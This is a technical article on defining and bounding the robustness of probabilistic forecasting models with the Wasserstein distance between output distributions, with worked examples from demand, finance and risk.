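# Robustness of probabilistic predictions measured by the Wasserstein distance between output distributions

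## Predictive distributions and the distance between them

For each input, a probabilistic model returns a probability distribution over possible outcomes, called its predictive distribution, rather than a single value. For example, a weather service may give a 70 per cent chance of rain, and a sales forecast may give a probability to every possible level of demand. Such a model is robust, in the sense used here, if small changes to its input produce only small changes in its predictive distribution. Making this definition precise requires a measure of the distance between two distributions. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) defines robustness for forecasting models using the Wasserstein distance, which treats probability as mass that has to be moved from one place to another.

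Most of the examples come from forecasting. A forecaster uses past values (sales, electricity load, exchange rates) to predict future ones. The horizon is the number of time steps ahead, and a multi-horizon forecast covers several steps at once.

### How models express a distribution

Specifying a distribution over the real numbers can take infinitely many values, so a model has to output a compressed form. The most compact way is to fix a family in advance, such as the normal or Student's t, and output only its parameters for each step. A mean and a standard deviation, for example, fully determine a normal distribution. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) classifies large forecasting models, which train on many series in advance and then predict new series, by their form of output, and reports that Lag-Llama uses Student's t in this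 way. The drawback is that the chosen family limits the shape of the distribution. If demand is skewed and the family is symmetric, the prediction intervals will be wrong however well the model has learned.

Other models output quantiles. The quantile at level 0.9 is the value below which the outcome falls with probability 0.9, and a typical model outputs quantiles at levels 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. These models don't need to assume a distribution family, but they give no direct information beyond their outermost levels. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, warn against extrapolating from such a grid to the 1st or 99th percentile. Half of the sixteen models in the 2026 taxonomy output quantiles, including Chronos-2, TimesFM and Moirai 2.0.

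The remaining form is a set of sample paths. A model such as Sundial generates many complete possible futures, and the share of paths that end up in a range estimates the probability of that range. The original Chronos also produces sample paths, but it first divides the number line into bins. At each step, it gives every bin a probability and draws the next value from that distribution.

Unlike quantiles for each step, paths capture the dependence between steps. Suppose a shop will sell either 10 or 20 crates on each of two days, with equal probability. If the days always move together, the two-day total is 20 or 40. If they always move in opposite directions, the total is always 30. Each day's own distribution, called its marginal distribution, is the same in both cases; only the joint distribution of the two days differs. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove in general that marginals never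 determine the probability of events that depend on the whole path. One can therefore always compute quantiles from paths, but generating paths from quantiles requires an extra assumption about dependence. The later Chronos models nevertheless switched from paths to quantiles, and their developers reported better accuracy and much faster forecasts.

### Why comparing point forecasts is not enough

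A user can extract a point forecast from any of these forms. This is a single number per step, usually the mean or the median, and the distance it moves would be a convenient measure of robustness.

Suppose a model forecasts demand as a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 5, and a slight change to the input raises the standard deviation to 20. The mean and median are still 100, so the model is perfectly stable by any measure that uses only these point forecasts. But the Wasserstein distance between the two forecasts is about 12 units, and a warehouse that stocks up to the 95th percentile would order about 133 units instead of about 108.

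Differences in the mean and differences in the spread can also follow different patterns in real forecasts. Economists have long measured how much professional forecasters disagree, mostly by comparing their point predictions. *Measuring disagreement in probabilistic and density forecasts*, by Cumings-Menon, Shin and Sill, instead compares whole distributions, applying a Wasserstein-based measure to the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters from 2001 to 2019. For inflation, disagreement about the mean rose with the horizon and then fell, while disagreement about the standard deviation more or less kept rising up to the longest horizon. Comparing only the means would therefore suggest that the forecasters came closer together on the distant future. The study compares forecasters, not perturbed inputs, so it is not evidence about the robustness of any model.

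### Moving probability mass

In 1781 Gaspard Monge posed the problem of carrying a pile of sand into a ditch of equal volume at the least cost. Put one distribution in place of the pile and another in place of the ditch, and let the cost of moving a grain be the distance it travels. Monge required all the sand at one spot to go to one destination, which is too strict. If the first distribution puts everything on 0 and the second is split evenly between −1 and 1, no such assignment exists. Leonid Kantorovich removed the obstacle in 1942 by letting the mass at a spot go to several places, as Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical Optimal Transport*, recount. A transport plan in his sense is a joint distribution for a pair (X, Y) in which X on its own follows the first distribution, P, and Y on its own follows the second, Q. The 1-Wasserstein distance, or W1, is the average distance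 travelled under the best plan:

W1(P, Q) = min E|X − Y|, over all plans with X ~ P and Y ~ Q.

(The name honours Leonid Vasershtein, who did not originate the distance. Chewi and colleagues note that it has stuck all the same.)

A shop forecasts sales of 10 or 20 crates, each with probability ½. After a small change in the input, the forecast is 0 crates with probability ¼ and 20 crates with probability ¾. One plan for turning the first forecast into the second moves a probability mass of ¼ from 10 to 0 and another ¼ from 10 to 20, and leaves the mass already at 20 in place. Half of the total mass moves 10 crates, so the average distance is 5 crates. Another plan moves ¼ from 20 to 0 and all the mass at 10 to 20, for an average of 10 crates. W1 is the smallest average distance over all possible plans, which here is 5 crates. It has the same units as the outcome, so if sales were counted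 in bottles, at twelve to the crate, the distance would be 60.

Searching over all plans sounds laborious. On the number line it is unnecessary, because the best plan simply keeps everything in order: the lowest mass of P goes to the lowest mass of Q, and so on upwards. Write F and G for the cumulative distribution functions, so that F(t) is the probability under P of an outcome of at most t, and F⁻¹(u) for the quantile at level u. Then

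W1(P, Q) = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)| du = ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt,

where the last integral runs over the whole line. The first expression is the average gap between matching quantiles. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) traces it to a 1957 paper by the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who wrote it down for a general exponent, of which W1 is the simplest case. The second expression is the area between the two cumulative curves.

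The area formula follows from the amount of mass that must cross each point t on the line. P has mass F(t) at or below t and Q has mass G(t) there, so every transport plan moves at least |F(t) − G(t)| across t. Integrating this amount over all t gives a lower bound on the total distance travelled. The order-preserving plan attains this bound because it never moves mass across t in both directions.

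In the shop's case, the quantiles of the old forecast are 10 for the lower half of the levels and 20 for the upper half. Those of the new forecast are 0 for the lowest quarter and 20 for the rest. The gaps over the four quarters are 10, 10, 0 and 0, which average 5. The area between the cumulative distribution functions is also 5, because they differ by ¼ all the way from 0 to 20.

The figure of 12 units for the demand forecast is the average gap between the two forecasts' quantiles. A quantile of a normal distribution is the mean plus z times the standard deviation, where z is the matching quantile of the standard normal, so the two forecasts differ by 15|z| at each level. The average of |z| is √(2/π), about 0.798, which gives a distance of 11.97. Cumings-Menon and colleagues work mainly with the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the square root of the average squared gap. For this pair it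 is 15, so figures for the two distances are not interchangeable.

How accurately one can compute W1 for a real model depends on the form of its output. With sample paths, one sorts the two sets of values at a single horizon, pairs them in order and averages the gaps. With quantiles, one can compare the distributions only at the levels on the grid. If the two demand forecasts came as nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9, a plain average of the nine gaps would give about 9.7 instead of 12, because the largest gaps lie in the tails, outside those levels.

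### Expected values, means and medians

There is a second way to arrive at W1, and it is the one that matters most for anyone who acts on a forecast. Let f be a function of the outcome with slope at most 1, which is to say that f(x) and f(y) never differ by more than |x − y|. A cost that changes by at most one euro for each additional crate is such a function. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality is the theorem that W1 equals the largest difference in expected value that any function of this kind can show:

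The Wasserstein-1 distance between two distributions P and Q is W1(P, Q) = max { E f(X) − E f(Y) }, where X ~ P, Y ~ Q, and the maximum is over all functions f with slope at most 1.

One half of this takes a line to prove. Under any transport plan, E f(X) − E f(Y) is the average of f(X) − f(Y), which cannot exceed the average of |X − Y|. The smallest such average over all plans is W1, so E f(X) − E f(Y) is at most W1. The harder half is to show that some f reaches this limit, which Chewi and colleagues derive from a more general duality theorem that they take from the literature. In practice, any plan gives an upper bound on W1 and any f gives a lower bound, so if the two bounds are equal, they equal W1. For the shop, f(x) = 10 − |x − 10| has an expected value of 5 under the old forecast and 0 under the new one. The difference of 5 equals the average distance under the plan above, so no other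 plan can have a smaller average distance.

The mean is a special case. The function f(x) = x has slope 1, and so does f(x) = −x, so

|mean of P − mean of Q| ≤ W1(P, Q).

*Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) derives the same inequality in one line from Jensen's inequality. If a model's predictive distribution moves by at most 2 units in W1, its mean forecast moves by at most 2 units. The converse does not hold. In the shop example, the mean stays at 15 crates even though the distribution moves by 5 in W1.

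The median can change by much more than W1. For example, a firm waiting to hear about a large contract might expect sales close to 100 if it loses and close to 200 if it wins, each with a standard deviation of 1. The forecast gives losing a probability of 51 per cent. If a small change in the input lowers that to 49 per cent, 2 per cent of the mass has to move 100 units, so W1 is 2. The mean rises from 149 to 151, but the median rises from about 102 to about 198.

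This happens only when the forecast has very little probability near its middle. If the distribution is single-peaked and symmetric, the median and the mean coincide and the problem disappears. But Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out that a model trained to minimise absolute error typically returns the median as its point forecast, so an experiment that scores point forecasts may be scoring a quantity that a W1 bound does not control.

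### Perturbations, attacks and certificates

Researchers on robustness use the Wasserstein distance for different purposes. Many apply it to data. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) is about prediction intervals when the data no longer follow the distribution the model learned from, and *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) uses the distance between the true distribution of the data and that of a finite sample. Others use it to measure the change to a single input. For example, an image can be treated as a distribution of brightness over its pixels, with a limit on how far an attacker may move that brightness. Of these uses, only that of Yoon and colleagues concerns the robustness of predictive distributions. They measure the distance between the distribution a model returns for the original input and the one it returns for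 the altered input.

A perturbation is any change to the input, and the budget, η, is the largest size that a perturbation may have. How strongly a model reacts to perturbations is a matter of its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. With the output change in W1, and f now standing for the model itself, this is

L = sup W1(f(x), f(x′)) / ‖x − x′‖, over all pairs of different inputs x and x′.

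If a model has L = 3 and the perturbation budget is 0.5, its predictive distribution can move by at most 1.5. A proved upper bound like this is called a certificate. It holds for every perturbation within the budget, but it may be much larger than the largest movement that can actually occur.

An adversarial attack gives a lower bound on the worst case by searching, within the budget, for the most damaging perturbation. In the version that Yoon and colleagues use, the attacker picks a statistic of the forecast and a false target value for it, then looks for the small perturbation that brings the statistic's expected value as close to the target as possible. If the search finds a perturbation that moves the predictive distribution by 1.1, the worst case is at least 1.1, and the certificate limits it to at most 1.5. If the search had found only 0.2, the model might be robust or the search might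 have been poor, and we couldn't tell which without a tighter certificate.

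## Robustness defined as a bounded Wasserstein change

Attacks and certificates both presuppose a statement of how far a forecast may move, and under which changes of the input. Yoon and colleagues wrote one down for forecasting. It starts from a forecaster f, which takes past values x = (x₁, …, xₙ), along with any side information such as planned prices, and returns a joint distribution for the next m values, Y₁ to Yₘ. Two transformations go with it. The input transformation A turns the series into a changed series. The output transformation B turns the original forecast into the one we would like to see after the change, which is often just the original forecast again. For a robust forecaster,

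f(A(x)) ≈ B(f(x)).

The left side is the model's forecast from the changed input, and the right side is its old forecast, adjusted. Let μₜ be the distribution of horizon t alone on the left and μ′ₜ its counterpart on the right. The definition also needs a measure of how large the change of input was, d(x; A). The forecaster is then ε–η robust at x, with respect to A and B, if

d(x; A) < η implies W1(μₜ, μ′ₜ) < ε for every horizon t = 1, …, m.

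Here ε has the units of the outcome and η has the units of d. Suppose a shop's model forecasts tomorrow's sales as a normal distribution with mean 0.9 times today's sales, and the next day's sales as a normal distribution with mean 0.81 times today's, each with a fixed standard deviation. If today's figure changes by 10 crates, the two means move by 9 and 8.1 crates. W1 between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation is the difference between their means, so the model is robust with ε = 9 for changes of less than η = 10 crates. It is also robust with ε = 1,000, but that bound is too loose to be useful, so calling a model robust means little without specifying ε and η.

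Requiring a Lipschitz constant is stricter than requiring ε–η robustness. A model with constant L is ε–η robust with ε = Lη for every η, so a small enough change in its input barely moves its forecast. ε–η robustness alone allows jumps. For example, a model that rounds today's sales to the nearest crate and predicts that number for tomorrow can change its forecast by a whole crate when its input changes by a thousandth of a crate. This model has no finite Lipschitz constant, but it is ε–η robust with ε = η + 1.

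### Added noise and a moving window

In the simplest use of the definition, A adds a perturbation δ to the past values, B leaves the forecast unchanged, and d is the size of δ, which can be measured in several ways. In their experiments, Yoon and colleagues used a norm from *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the first attack on forecasters of this kind. The norm divides each change by the value that it changes and takes the Euclidean length of the result. If the size of δ is limited to 0.016, an attacker can change one share price in the series by 1.6 per cent, ten prices by about 0.5 per cent each, or a hundred by 0.16 per cent each.

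The other use has no counterpart in work on images. On Sunday a model forecasts sales for each day of the coming week, and on Monday evening the sales figure for that day arrives. A appends this figure to the series, and B drops Monday from the old forecast so that it lines up with the new one, which starts on Tuesday. The definition now concerns consistency, since it limits how much the forecast for a fixed date may change when the window moves forward.

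Here Yoon and colleagues measure the input change by the distance between the new observations and the model's own earlier point forecasts for them. The budget therefore limits how far the observations can be from the forecasts, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. If the model expected 100 crates on Monday and the shop sold 120, the true figure counts as a change of 20, while a false report of 100 counts as no change. They mention an alternative based on the likelihood the model gave to the new value. With a normal forecast, this amounts to half the square of the error, measured in standard deviations, so a miss of 10 crates counts as 2 if the forecast's standard deviation was 5 crates and as 50 if it was 1.

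In this setting, even a perfect forecaster can fail to be robust. In a random walk, suppose each day's value is the previous one plus an independent normal step with standard deviation 1. On Sunday, the correct forecast for Tuesday has a standard deviation of √2, because two steps remain. If Monday's value equals its expected value, the correct forecast for Tuesday keeps its mean, but its standard deviation falls to 1. The input change is 0 by the measure above, but W1 between the two forecasts is 0.33, so the correct forecaster is not robust for any ε below 0.33, whatever the input budget. New data should narrow a forecast, but an output transformation that only shifts the dates does not account for this.

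### Why the 1-Wasserstein distance

The main argument for W1 comes from the attacker's freedom to choose. A trader who relies on a share-price forecast may care about the return after ten days, about the payoff of an option to buy or sell at a fixed price on the tenth day, or about whether a limit order goes through, meaning whether the price reaches a set level at any time before then. Dang-Nhu and colleagues use all of these as statistics to forecast. A defender doesn't know which one an attacker will go for. The thing to keep small is therefore the worst case over perturbations δ and statistics χ together:

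sup over ‖δ‖ ≤ η and χ in F of E χ(f(x + δ)) − E χ(f(x)),

where F is the set of statistics the attacker can choose from. If F consists of all functions with slope at most L, then by Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality the largest difference for a given δ is exactly L times W1. A single bound on W1 covers all these statistics, including ones that nobody has thought of yet.

That covers the return and the two option payoffs on the traders' list, but not the limit orders. If the share last traded at 50 dollars, a one-dollar change in the price on the tenth day changes the return and each option payoff, expressed per dollar of the last price, by at most 1/50. If the forecast for that day moves by at most 2 dollars in W1, the expected value of each therefore moves by at most 0.04. An order to sell at 5 per cent above the last price goes through if the price touches 52.50 dollars, so the statistic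 jumps from 0 to 1 at that price and has no finite slope there. If a model shifts all its probability from a peak price of 52.49 dollars to one of 52.51, the forecast moves by only two cents in W1, but the probability of a sale goes from 0 to 1.

Some research does not choose a statistic. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) has the attacker maximise the forecast's mean squared error, and mentions attacks that steer the forecast towards a chosen false value only as future work. Error under attack does not measure how far the forecast moves, because a wrong forecast can move a long way towards the truth or stay wrong without moving.

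Yoon and colleagues also point out that users often read a forecast through its quantiles, even when the model draws samples, as the DeepAR network in their experiments does. Since W1 is the average gap between quantiles, a small W1 means the quantiles change little on average across levels. This is a fair reason to use W1, but it also applies to the 2-Wasserstein distance, and only the duality argument is specific to W1.

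### Gaps in the wording

The duality argument does not match the definition. The attacker's statistic χ can depend on the whole path, from the first horizon to the last, so duality yields the W1 distance between joint distributions, whereas the definition compares distributions one horizon at a time.

In a variant of the earlier example of two days that always move together, each day's value is standard normal and the two values are equal. After a perturbation, each day is still standard normal, but the second value is the negative of the first. W1 is 0 at both horizons, so the forecaster passes for every ε. Yet the standard deviation of the two-day sum has fallen from 2 to 0. Someone who stocks up once for both days, to the 95th percentile of total demand, would hold 3.29 units above the mean before the perturbation and none above it afterwards.

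The joint distributions, by contrast, are about 1.6 apart in Wasserstein distance when the distance between paths is Euclidean. Flipping the sign of the second day's value turns one distribution into the other and moves each path (z, z) by 2|z|, which averages about 1.6. No transport plan has a smaller average, because the function (|y₁ + y₂| − |y₁ − y₂|)/2 has slope 1. Its expected value drops from about 0.8 to about −0.8, so the distance is at least about 1.6.

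A bound on the joint distance implies the same bound at every horizon, because two paths are never further apart on a single day than they are overall. The example shows that the converse is false. Per-horizon bounds still cover any quantity that adds up day by day. If each day's mean moves by less than ε, expected total sales over m days move by less than mε. Per-horizon bounds also apply to models that output only quantiles for each step.

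The test can also miss large changes in the output distribution. For added noise, Yoon and colleagues define A as adding the δ within the budget that moves the mean forecast furthest at the horizons under attack, which may not be the δ that moves the distribution furthest. Suppose a model forecasts a normal distribution from the last two days of sales. Its mean is the average of the two values, and its standard deviation is 5 plus the gap between them, on the idea that erratic sales are hard to predict. Sales were 100 on both days, and the budget is 10 in Euclidean length. The attacker moves the mean most by adding 7.1 to both days. The mean then rises by 7.1, the standard deviation stays at 5, and W1 is 7.1. If the attacker instead adds 7.1 to one day and subtracts it from the other, the mean doesn't move, but the standard deviation rises to about 19 and W1 is 11.3. With ε = 8, the model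 passes the test as written, even though a perturbation of the same size can move its output distribution by more than ε.

Another small error is that the search for the worst perturbation includes those of size exactly η, while the definition applies only to sizes below η. In many models the mean moves further the more the input changes, so the worst perturbation has size exactly η. If the search and the definition use the same η, the condition d < η is then false and the model passes automatically, however much its output changes.

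Both problems disappear if the requirement covers every perturbation. Write fₜ(x) for the predictive distribution at horizon t. The stronger version of ε–η robustness at x is

W1(fₜ(x′), fₜ(x)) < ε for every horizon t and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ < η.

This is presumably what Yoon and colleagues meant. Their argument for W1 takes the supremum over all perturbations within the budget, and the reasoning behind their guarantee for forecasters smoothed with random noise also covers all of these perturbations.

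### Earlier definitions of the same kind

Bounding the distance between output distributions was not a new idea in 2022. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, used it to say what it means to treat similar people similarly. Their example is an advertising network that decides which credit card to show a visitor. The decision is random, so each person x receives a distribution M(x) over the possible cards. Given a measure d(x, y) of how much two people differ in what matters for the decision, the mapping is fair if

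D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people,

where D is a distance between distributions. (Showing everybody the same mixture of cards satisfies this trivially, which is why they look for the mapping with the smallest loss among the fair ones.)

For D they considered total variation and the log ratio, but not W1. Total variation, for a finite set of outcomes, is half the summed difference in probability. The log ratio is the largest logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of any outcome. Total variation never exceeds 1, so it works only if d is scaled to put very different people at a distance near 1. The log ratio has no upper limit and is much stricter about rare outcomes. Suppose two people are 0.1 apart, and the first sees a premium card with probability 0.01. Total variation allows the second to see it with probability 0.11, eleven times as often, while the log ratio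 allows at most 0.01105. When D is the log ratio, the definition includes differential privacy as a special case, where x and y are databases and d grows with the number of records in which they differ.

Credit cards have no natural order, so there is no distance between them over which to move probability mass. Dwork and colleagues instead apply the Wasserstein distance, which they call the earthmover distance, to the inputs. They use it to measure how far apart two groups of people are, and hence to determine whether fairness to individuals will also equalise outcomes between the groups.

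The case for W1 is stronger when outcomes lie on a scale. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. Given a state and an action, the model returns a distribution over the next state. Suppose the environment moves an object one metre to the left or right with equal probability, and the model has learned 1.01 metres instead. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, is infinite because the two distributions share no outcome. Total variation is 1, the maximum, and would still be 1 if the model had learned 50 metres. W1 is one centimetre. The same reasoning applies to predictions of sales or electricity load.

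They wanted the distance for planning rather than for defence against attacks. A planner applies its model repeatedly, feeding each predicted state back in, so small errors can grow. If the model stretches the W1 distance between two state distributions by a factor of at most K at each step, a change in the starting state grows by a factor of at most Kⁿ over n steps. A model whose one-step prediction is off by at most Δ will be off by at most Δ(1 + K + … + Kⁿ⁻¹) after n steps. With Δ = 0.1 and ten steps, this bound is 1 for K = 1 and about 11.3 for K = 1.5. Errors can grow in the same way in forecasters that build a path by feeding each value back into the model, so a constant that looks harmless for one step can allow a large change many steps ahead.

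The stronger version of ε–η robustness is nearly a special case of a definition that Pinot, Meunier and colleagues gave in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019). They studied image classifiers that add random noise inside the network, so that one picture yields a distribution over labels. Such a classifier is robust if, for all but a fraction γ of inputs, no perturbation within the budget moves the output distribution by more than ε. The definition does not specify the distance. With W1 as the distance and γ set to 0, it matches the stronger version for a single horizon at practically every input, apart from a strict inequality. Yoon and colleagues' statement that they know of no earlier formal concept of this kind refers to probabilistic forecasting models.

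Pinot and colleagues compared distances by how well they fit the task, how many other distances they control, and how easy they are to compute. In their view, total variation fits classification best, but it is hard to compute. They chose the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence as a limiting case. It bounds total variation and has a simple formula for common kinds of noise. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) also bounds the gap between the ordinary error rate and the error rate under attack for classifiers that are robust under this divergence.

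The Rényi divergence between two forecasts can depend heavily on their spread, even when the difference between their means is fixed. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by a, the divergence of order λ is λa²/(2σ²). If the mean moves from 100 crates to 101, the divergence is 0.02λ when σ is 5 crates and 50λ when σ is 0.1, which is 2,500 times as much. W1 is one crate in both cases. Someone who pays for each crate of error will prefer W1, while someone who wants to know whether the two forecasts contradict each other may well prefer the divergence.

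### Hampel's definition

Statisticians used "robust" in a different sense long before the definitions above. *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971) applies the term to estimators, such as the sample mean, which turn a data set into a number. An estimator is robust in this sense if a small change in the distribution that generates the data causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimate, uniformly over sample sizes. The input that changes is therefore a distribution, whereas in the definitions above it is a single input to the model. The estimate varies only because the data are random, whereas a predictive distribution expresses a model's uncertainty about a particular future outcome.

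Hampel measured changes with the Prokhorov distance. This distance is at most ε if some transport plan moves all but a fraction ε of the mass by no more than ε, however far the rest moves. If 1 per cent of standard normal data is replaced with the value 1,000,000, the distribution changes by at most 0.01, but its mean jumps to 10,000. The sample mean is therefore not robust. Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, find his definition unsuitable for finance. Under it, the expected loss fails and Value at Risk, a quantile of the losses, essentially passes, because it does not depend on how large the losses beyond that quantile are. After the financial crisis, that looked like a poor reason to recommend a risk measure. Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle replace the division into robust and not robust with degrees of robustness,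 using finer distances that include the Wasserstein family.

Chen, Xu and Zähle (2024), in *Distributional stability of sparse inverse covariance matrix estimators*, add that Hampel's definition requires no explicit bound on how far the estimate may move. They credit Guo and Xu with addressing this by measuring the change in the estimator's distribution in W1 and looking for a Lipschitz constant, and they prove a bound of this type for their own estimator. By this measure the sample mean is robust, with a Lipschitz constant of 1. If we pair the observations from the two data distributions by the best transport plan, the two averages differ by at most the average difference within the pairs, so the distribution of the sample mean moves by no more than W1 between the data distributions. The estimator hasn't changed, but the contamination at 1,000,000 now counts as a change of about 10,000 in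 the data distribution instead of 0.01.

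## What a small Wasserstein distance guarantees and what it does not

How much a limit of ε on W1 helps depends on what people use the forecast for. It directly limits the change in many expected losses and in the usual accuracy score. It constrains the probability of crossing a threshold much less, and it does not distinguish a rare disaster from a small certain loss.

### Costs and decisions

A warehouse pays 1 euro for each unit it has left over and loses 19 euros for each unit it is short. Its best order is the 95th percentile of demand, because at that level the chance of selling one more unit is 1 in 20. In an earlier example, a perturbation left the mean of a normal demand forecast at 100 but raised its standard deviation from 5 to 20. W1 between the two forecasts is about 12 units, but the best order rises by 25 units, from 108 to 133.

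Suppose first that the warehouse has already ordered 108 units. Its cost then depends only on demand and changes by at most 19 euros per unit of demand. If a cost changes by at most L per unit, duality implies that the expected cost changes by at most L times W1, a bound that *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) also uses. Here the bound is about 227 euros. The expected cost actually rises by 89 euros, from 10 under the original forecast to 99 under the perturbed one.

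The warehouse may also act on the perturbed forecast and order 133 units. To see what that can cost, write C_P(q) for the expected cost of ordering q under the original forecast P, and C_Q(q) for the same under the perturbed forecast Q. Let q* be the best order under P and q′ the best order under Q. If W1(P, Q) is at most ε, then

C_P(q′) ≤ C_Q(q′) + Lε ≤ C_Q(q*) + Lε ≤ C_P(q*) + 2Lε.

The outer steps replace one forecast with the other, which changes the expected cost by at most Lε each time. The middle step holds because no order has a lower expected cost than q′ under Q. So, under the original forecast, the expected cost of acting on the perturbed forecast is at most 2Lε higher than that of acting on the original. For the warehouse, this bound is 455 euros, while the actual increase is 23 euros, from 10 to 33.

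Part of this slack comes from the factor 2L. The difference in cost between two orders changes by at most 1 + 19 = 20 euros per unit of demand, so 20 can replace 2L = 38, which lowers the limit to 239 euros. When the two unit costs are equal, this replacement doesn't lower the limit, and 2Lε can be nearly exact. Suppose a caterer loses 1 euro for each meal left over or missing. The forecast gives a 52 per cent chance of no guests and a 48 per cent chance of 100 guests, so the best order is 0 meals, with an expected cost of 48 euros. A perturbation changes the probabilities to 49.9 and 50.1 per cent, which is a W1 of 2.1 meals, and the best order becomes 100 meals. Under the original forecast, that order has an expected cost of 52 euros, which is 4 euros more than the best order, compared with a limit of 4.2 euros.

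The caterer's cost barely changes, but the order jumps from nothing to 100 meals. A small W1 limits the change in the best decision only under further conditions. *A Regression-Based Prediction-Correction Method for Stochastic Time-Varying Optimization Problems* (2025) gives two. The cost must curve upwards in the decision, with curvature at least μ, and the marginal cost of the decision must change by at most K for each unit of the outcome. The best decision then moves by at most (K/μ) times W1. With a squared-error cost, K and μ are equal and the best decision is the mean, so the mean moves by at most W1. Costs per unit left over or missing meet neither condition, because they have no curvature and the marginal cost of one more meal jumps from −1 to 1 euro as demand falls below the order.

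For a forecast that covers several days, a separate limit on W1 for each day still bounds the change in expected total cost if each day's cost depends only on that day's outcome. It does not if the cost depends on the outcomes of several days together, as when the warehouse can sell Monday's leftovers on Tuesday.

### Accuracy

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, grades a whole predictive distribution against the outcome y that occurred. Lower is better. For a distribution with cumulative distribution function F,

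CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(t) − I(t))² dt,

where I(t) is 1 if t is at least y and 0 otherwise. If the forecast puts all its mass on one value, the score is the absolute error. *Distributional regression* (2024) proves that the scores of two forecasts F and G for the same outcome differ by at most twice W1. Since a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b),

|CRPS(F, y) − CRPS(G, y)| ≤ ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| · |F(t) + G(t) − 2I(t)| dt
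≤ 2 ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt = 2 W1(F, G).

The second line holds because F + G − 2I lies between −2 and 2. A perturbation that moves a forecast by less than ε therefore worsens its CRPS by less than 2ε, whatever the outcome.

The factor 2 is needed because the score can change by almost twice the W1 distance. A forecast that puts all its mass on 100 scores 100 if the outcome is 0. Moving 1 per cent of that mass to 0 gives a forecast at a W1 distance of 1 from the original, and its score is 100 × 0.99² = 98.01, a change of almost 2.

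If the original forecast F was right, replacing it with G raises the expected CRPS by at most W1, rather than twice W1. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) recounts that when outcomes follow F, the expected CRPS of G is ∫ (F − G)² dt plus a term that does not depend on G. The integral is therefore the expected increase in CRPS from using G instead of F. The gap between two cumulative distribution functions never exceeds 1, so squaring it cannot make it larger, and the integral is at most ∫ |F − G| dt, which equals W1.

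These guarantees do not hold in reverse, so two forecasts can have the same score and still be far apart in Wasserstein distance. For example, a forecast that puts all its probability on 95 is 10 units from one that puts it all on 105, but both score 5 if the outcome is 100.

The bound extends to models that predict a whole field, such as a fluid's velocity at every point in space. It does not extend to the velocity at a single point, because two fields can be close in mean square and still differ greatly inside a tiny region. *Statistical Error Bounds for Generative Solvers of Chaotic PDEs* (2026) therefore scores averages over small neighbourhoods. The difference in CRPS is then at most twice W1 between the distributions of the fields, times a constant that grows as the neighbourhood shrinks.

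### Thresholds

Suppose a flood alarm goes off when the predicted water level is above 100 centimetres. If a perturbation moves all of the forecast's probability from 99.9 to 100.1, W1 is only 0.2 centimetres, but the probability of exceeding 100 goes from 0 to 1. As with the limit orders in the previous section, the function being averaged jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so its slope has no finite bound.

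When outcomes come in whole units, the problem is milder. "More than 100 crates" then means at least 101, so one can replace the step with a ramp that rises from 0 at 100 to 1 at 101. Every possible outcome keeps the same value, and the slope is now 1. The probability of crossing any threshold therefore changes by at most W1, counted in crates. (For prices in whole cents, the limit is 100 times W1 in dollars, which is seldom much use.)

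For continuous outcomes, a limit exists if one of the two distributions is nowhere too concentrated. Ross (2011), in *Fundamentals of Stein's method*, proves that if its density never exceeds C, then for every threshold

|P(X > t) − P(Y > t)| ≤ √(2C · W1).

The proof again replaces the step with a ramp, this time of width s. The ramp has slope 1/s, so its expected values under the two distributions differ by at most W1/s. Replacing the step adds an error of at most Cs/2, because the density bound C limits how much probability lies where the step and ramp differ. The sum of these two bounds is smallest at s = √(2W1/C), where it equals √(2C · W1).

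A normal forecast with standard deviation 5 has a density of at most 0.08, so if a perturbation moves it by a W1 distance of 0.19 units, the probability of crossing a threshold can change by at most 17.4 percentage points. A change almost this large is possible. Suppose the mean is 100 and the perturbation moves all the mass between 97.76 and 100 to just above 100. The W1 distance is then 0.19, and the probability of exceeding 100 rises from 50 to 67.3 per cent.

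If the perturbation had merely shifted the whole distribution by 0.19, no threshold probability would have changed by more than 1.5 points. Gaunt and Li (2022), in *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics*, note that the bound is usually too loose in this way. Their example is the suitably scaled average of n independent observations, whose distribution approaches a normal one as n grows. Both W1 and the largest difference in threshold probability shrink like 1/√n, but the bound shrinks only like the square root of that. Because the bound is proportional to the square root of ε, halving the permitted change in a threshold probability requires dividing ε by four.

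Gaunt and Li also cover unbounded densities. Forecasters often model demand for slow-moving goods with gamma distributions, some of which have a density that grows like 1/√y near zero. The bound is then proportional to the cube root of W1, so ε has to fall by a factor of eight to halve the bound. They extend the results to several dimensions, where the event might be that sales stay below a limit on every day of the week. This version requires W1 between the joint distributions, and its constant is not explicit.

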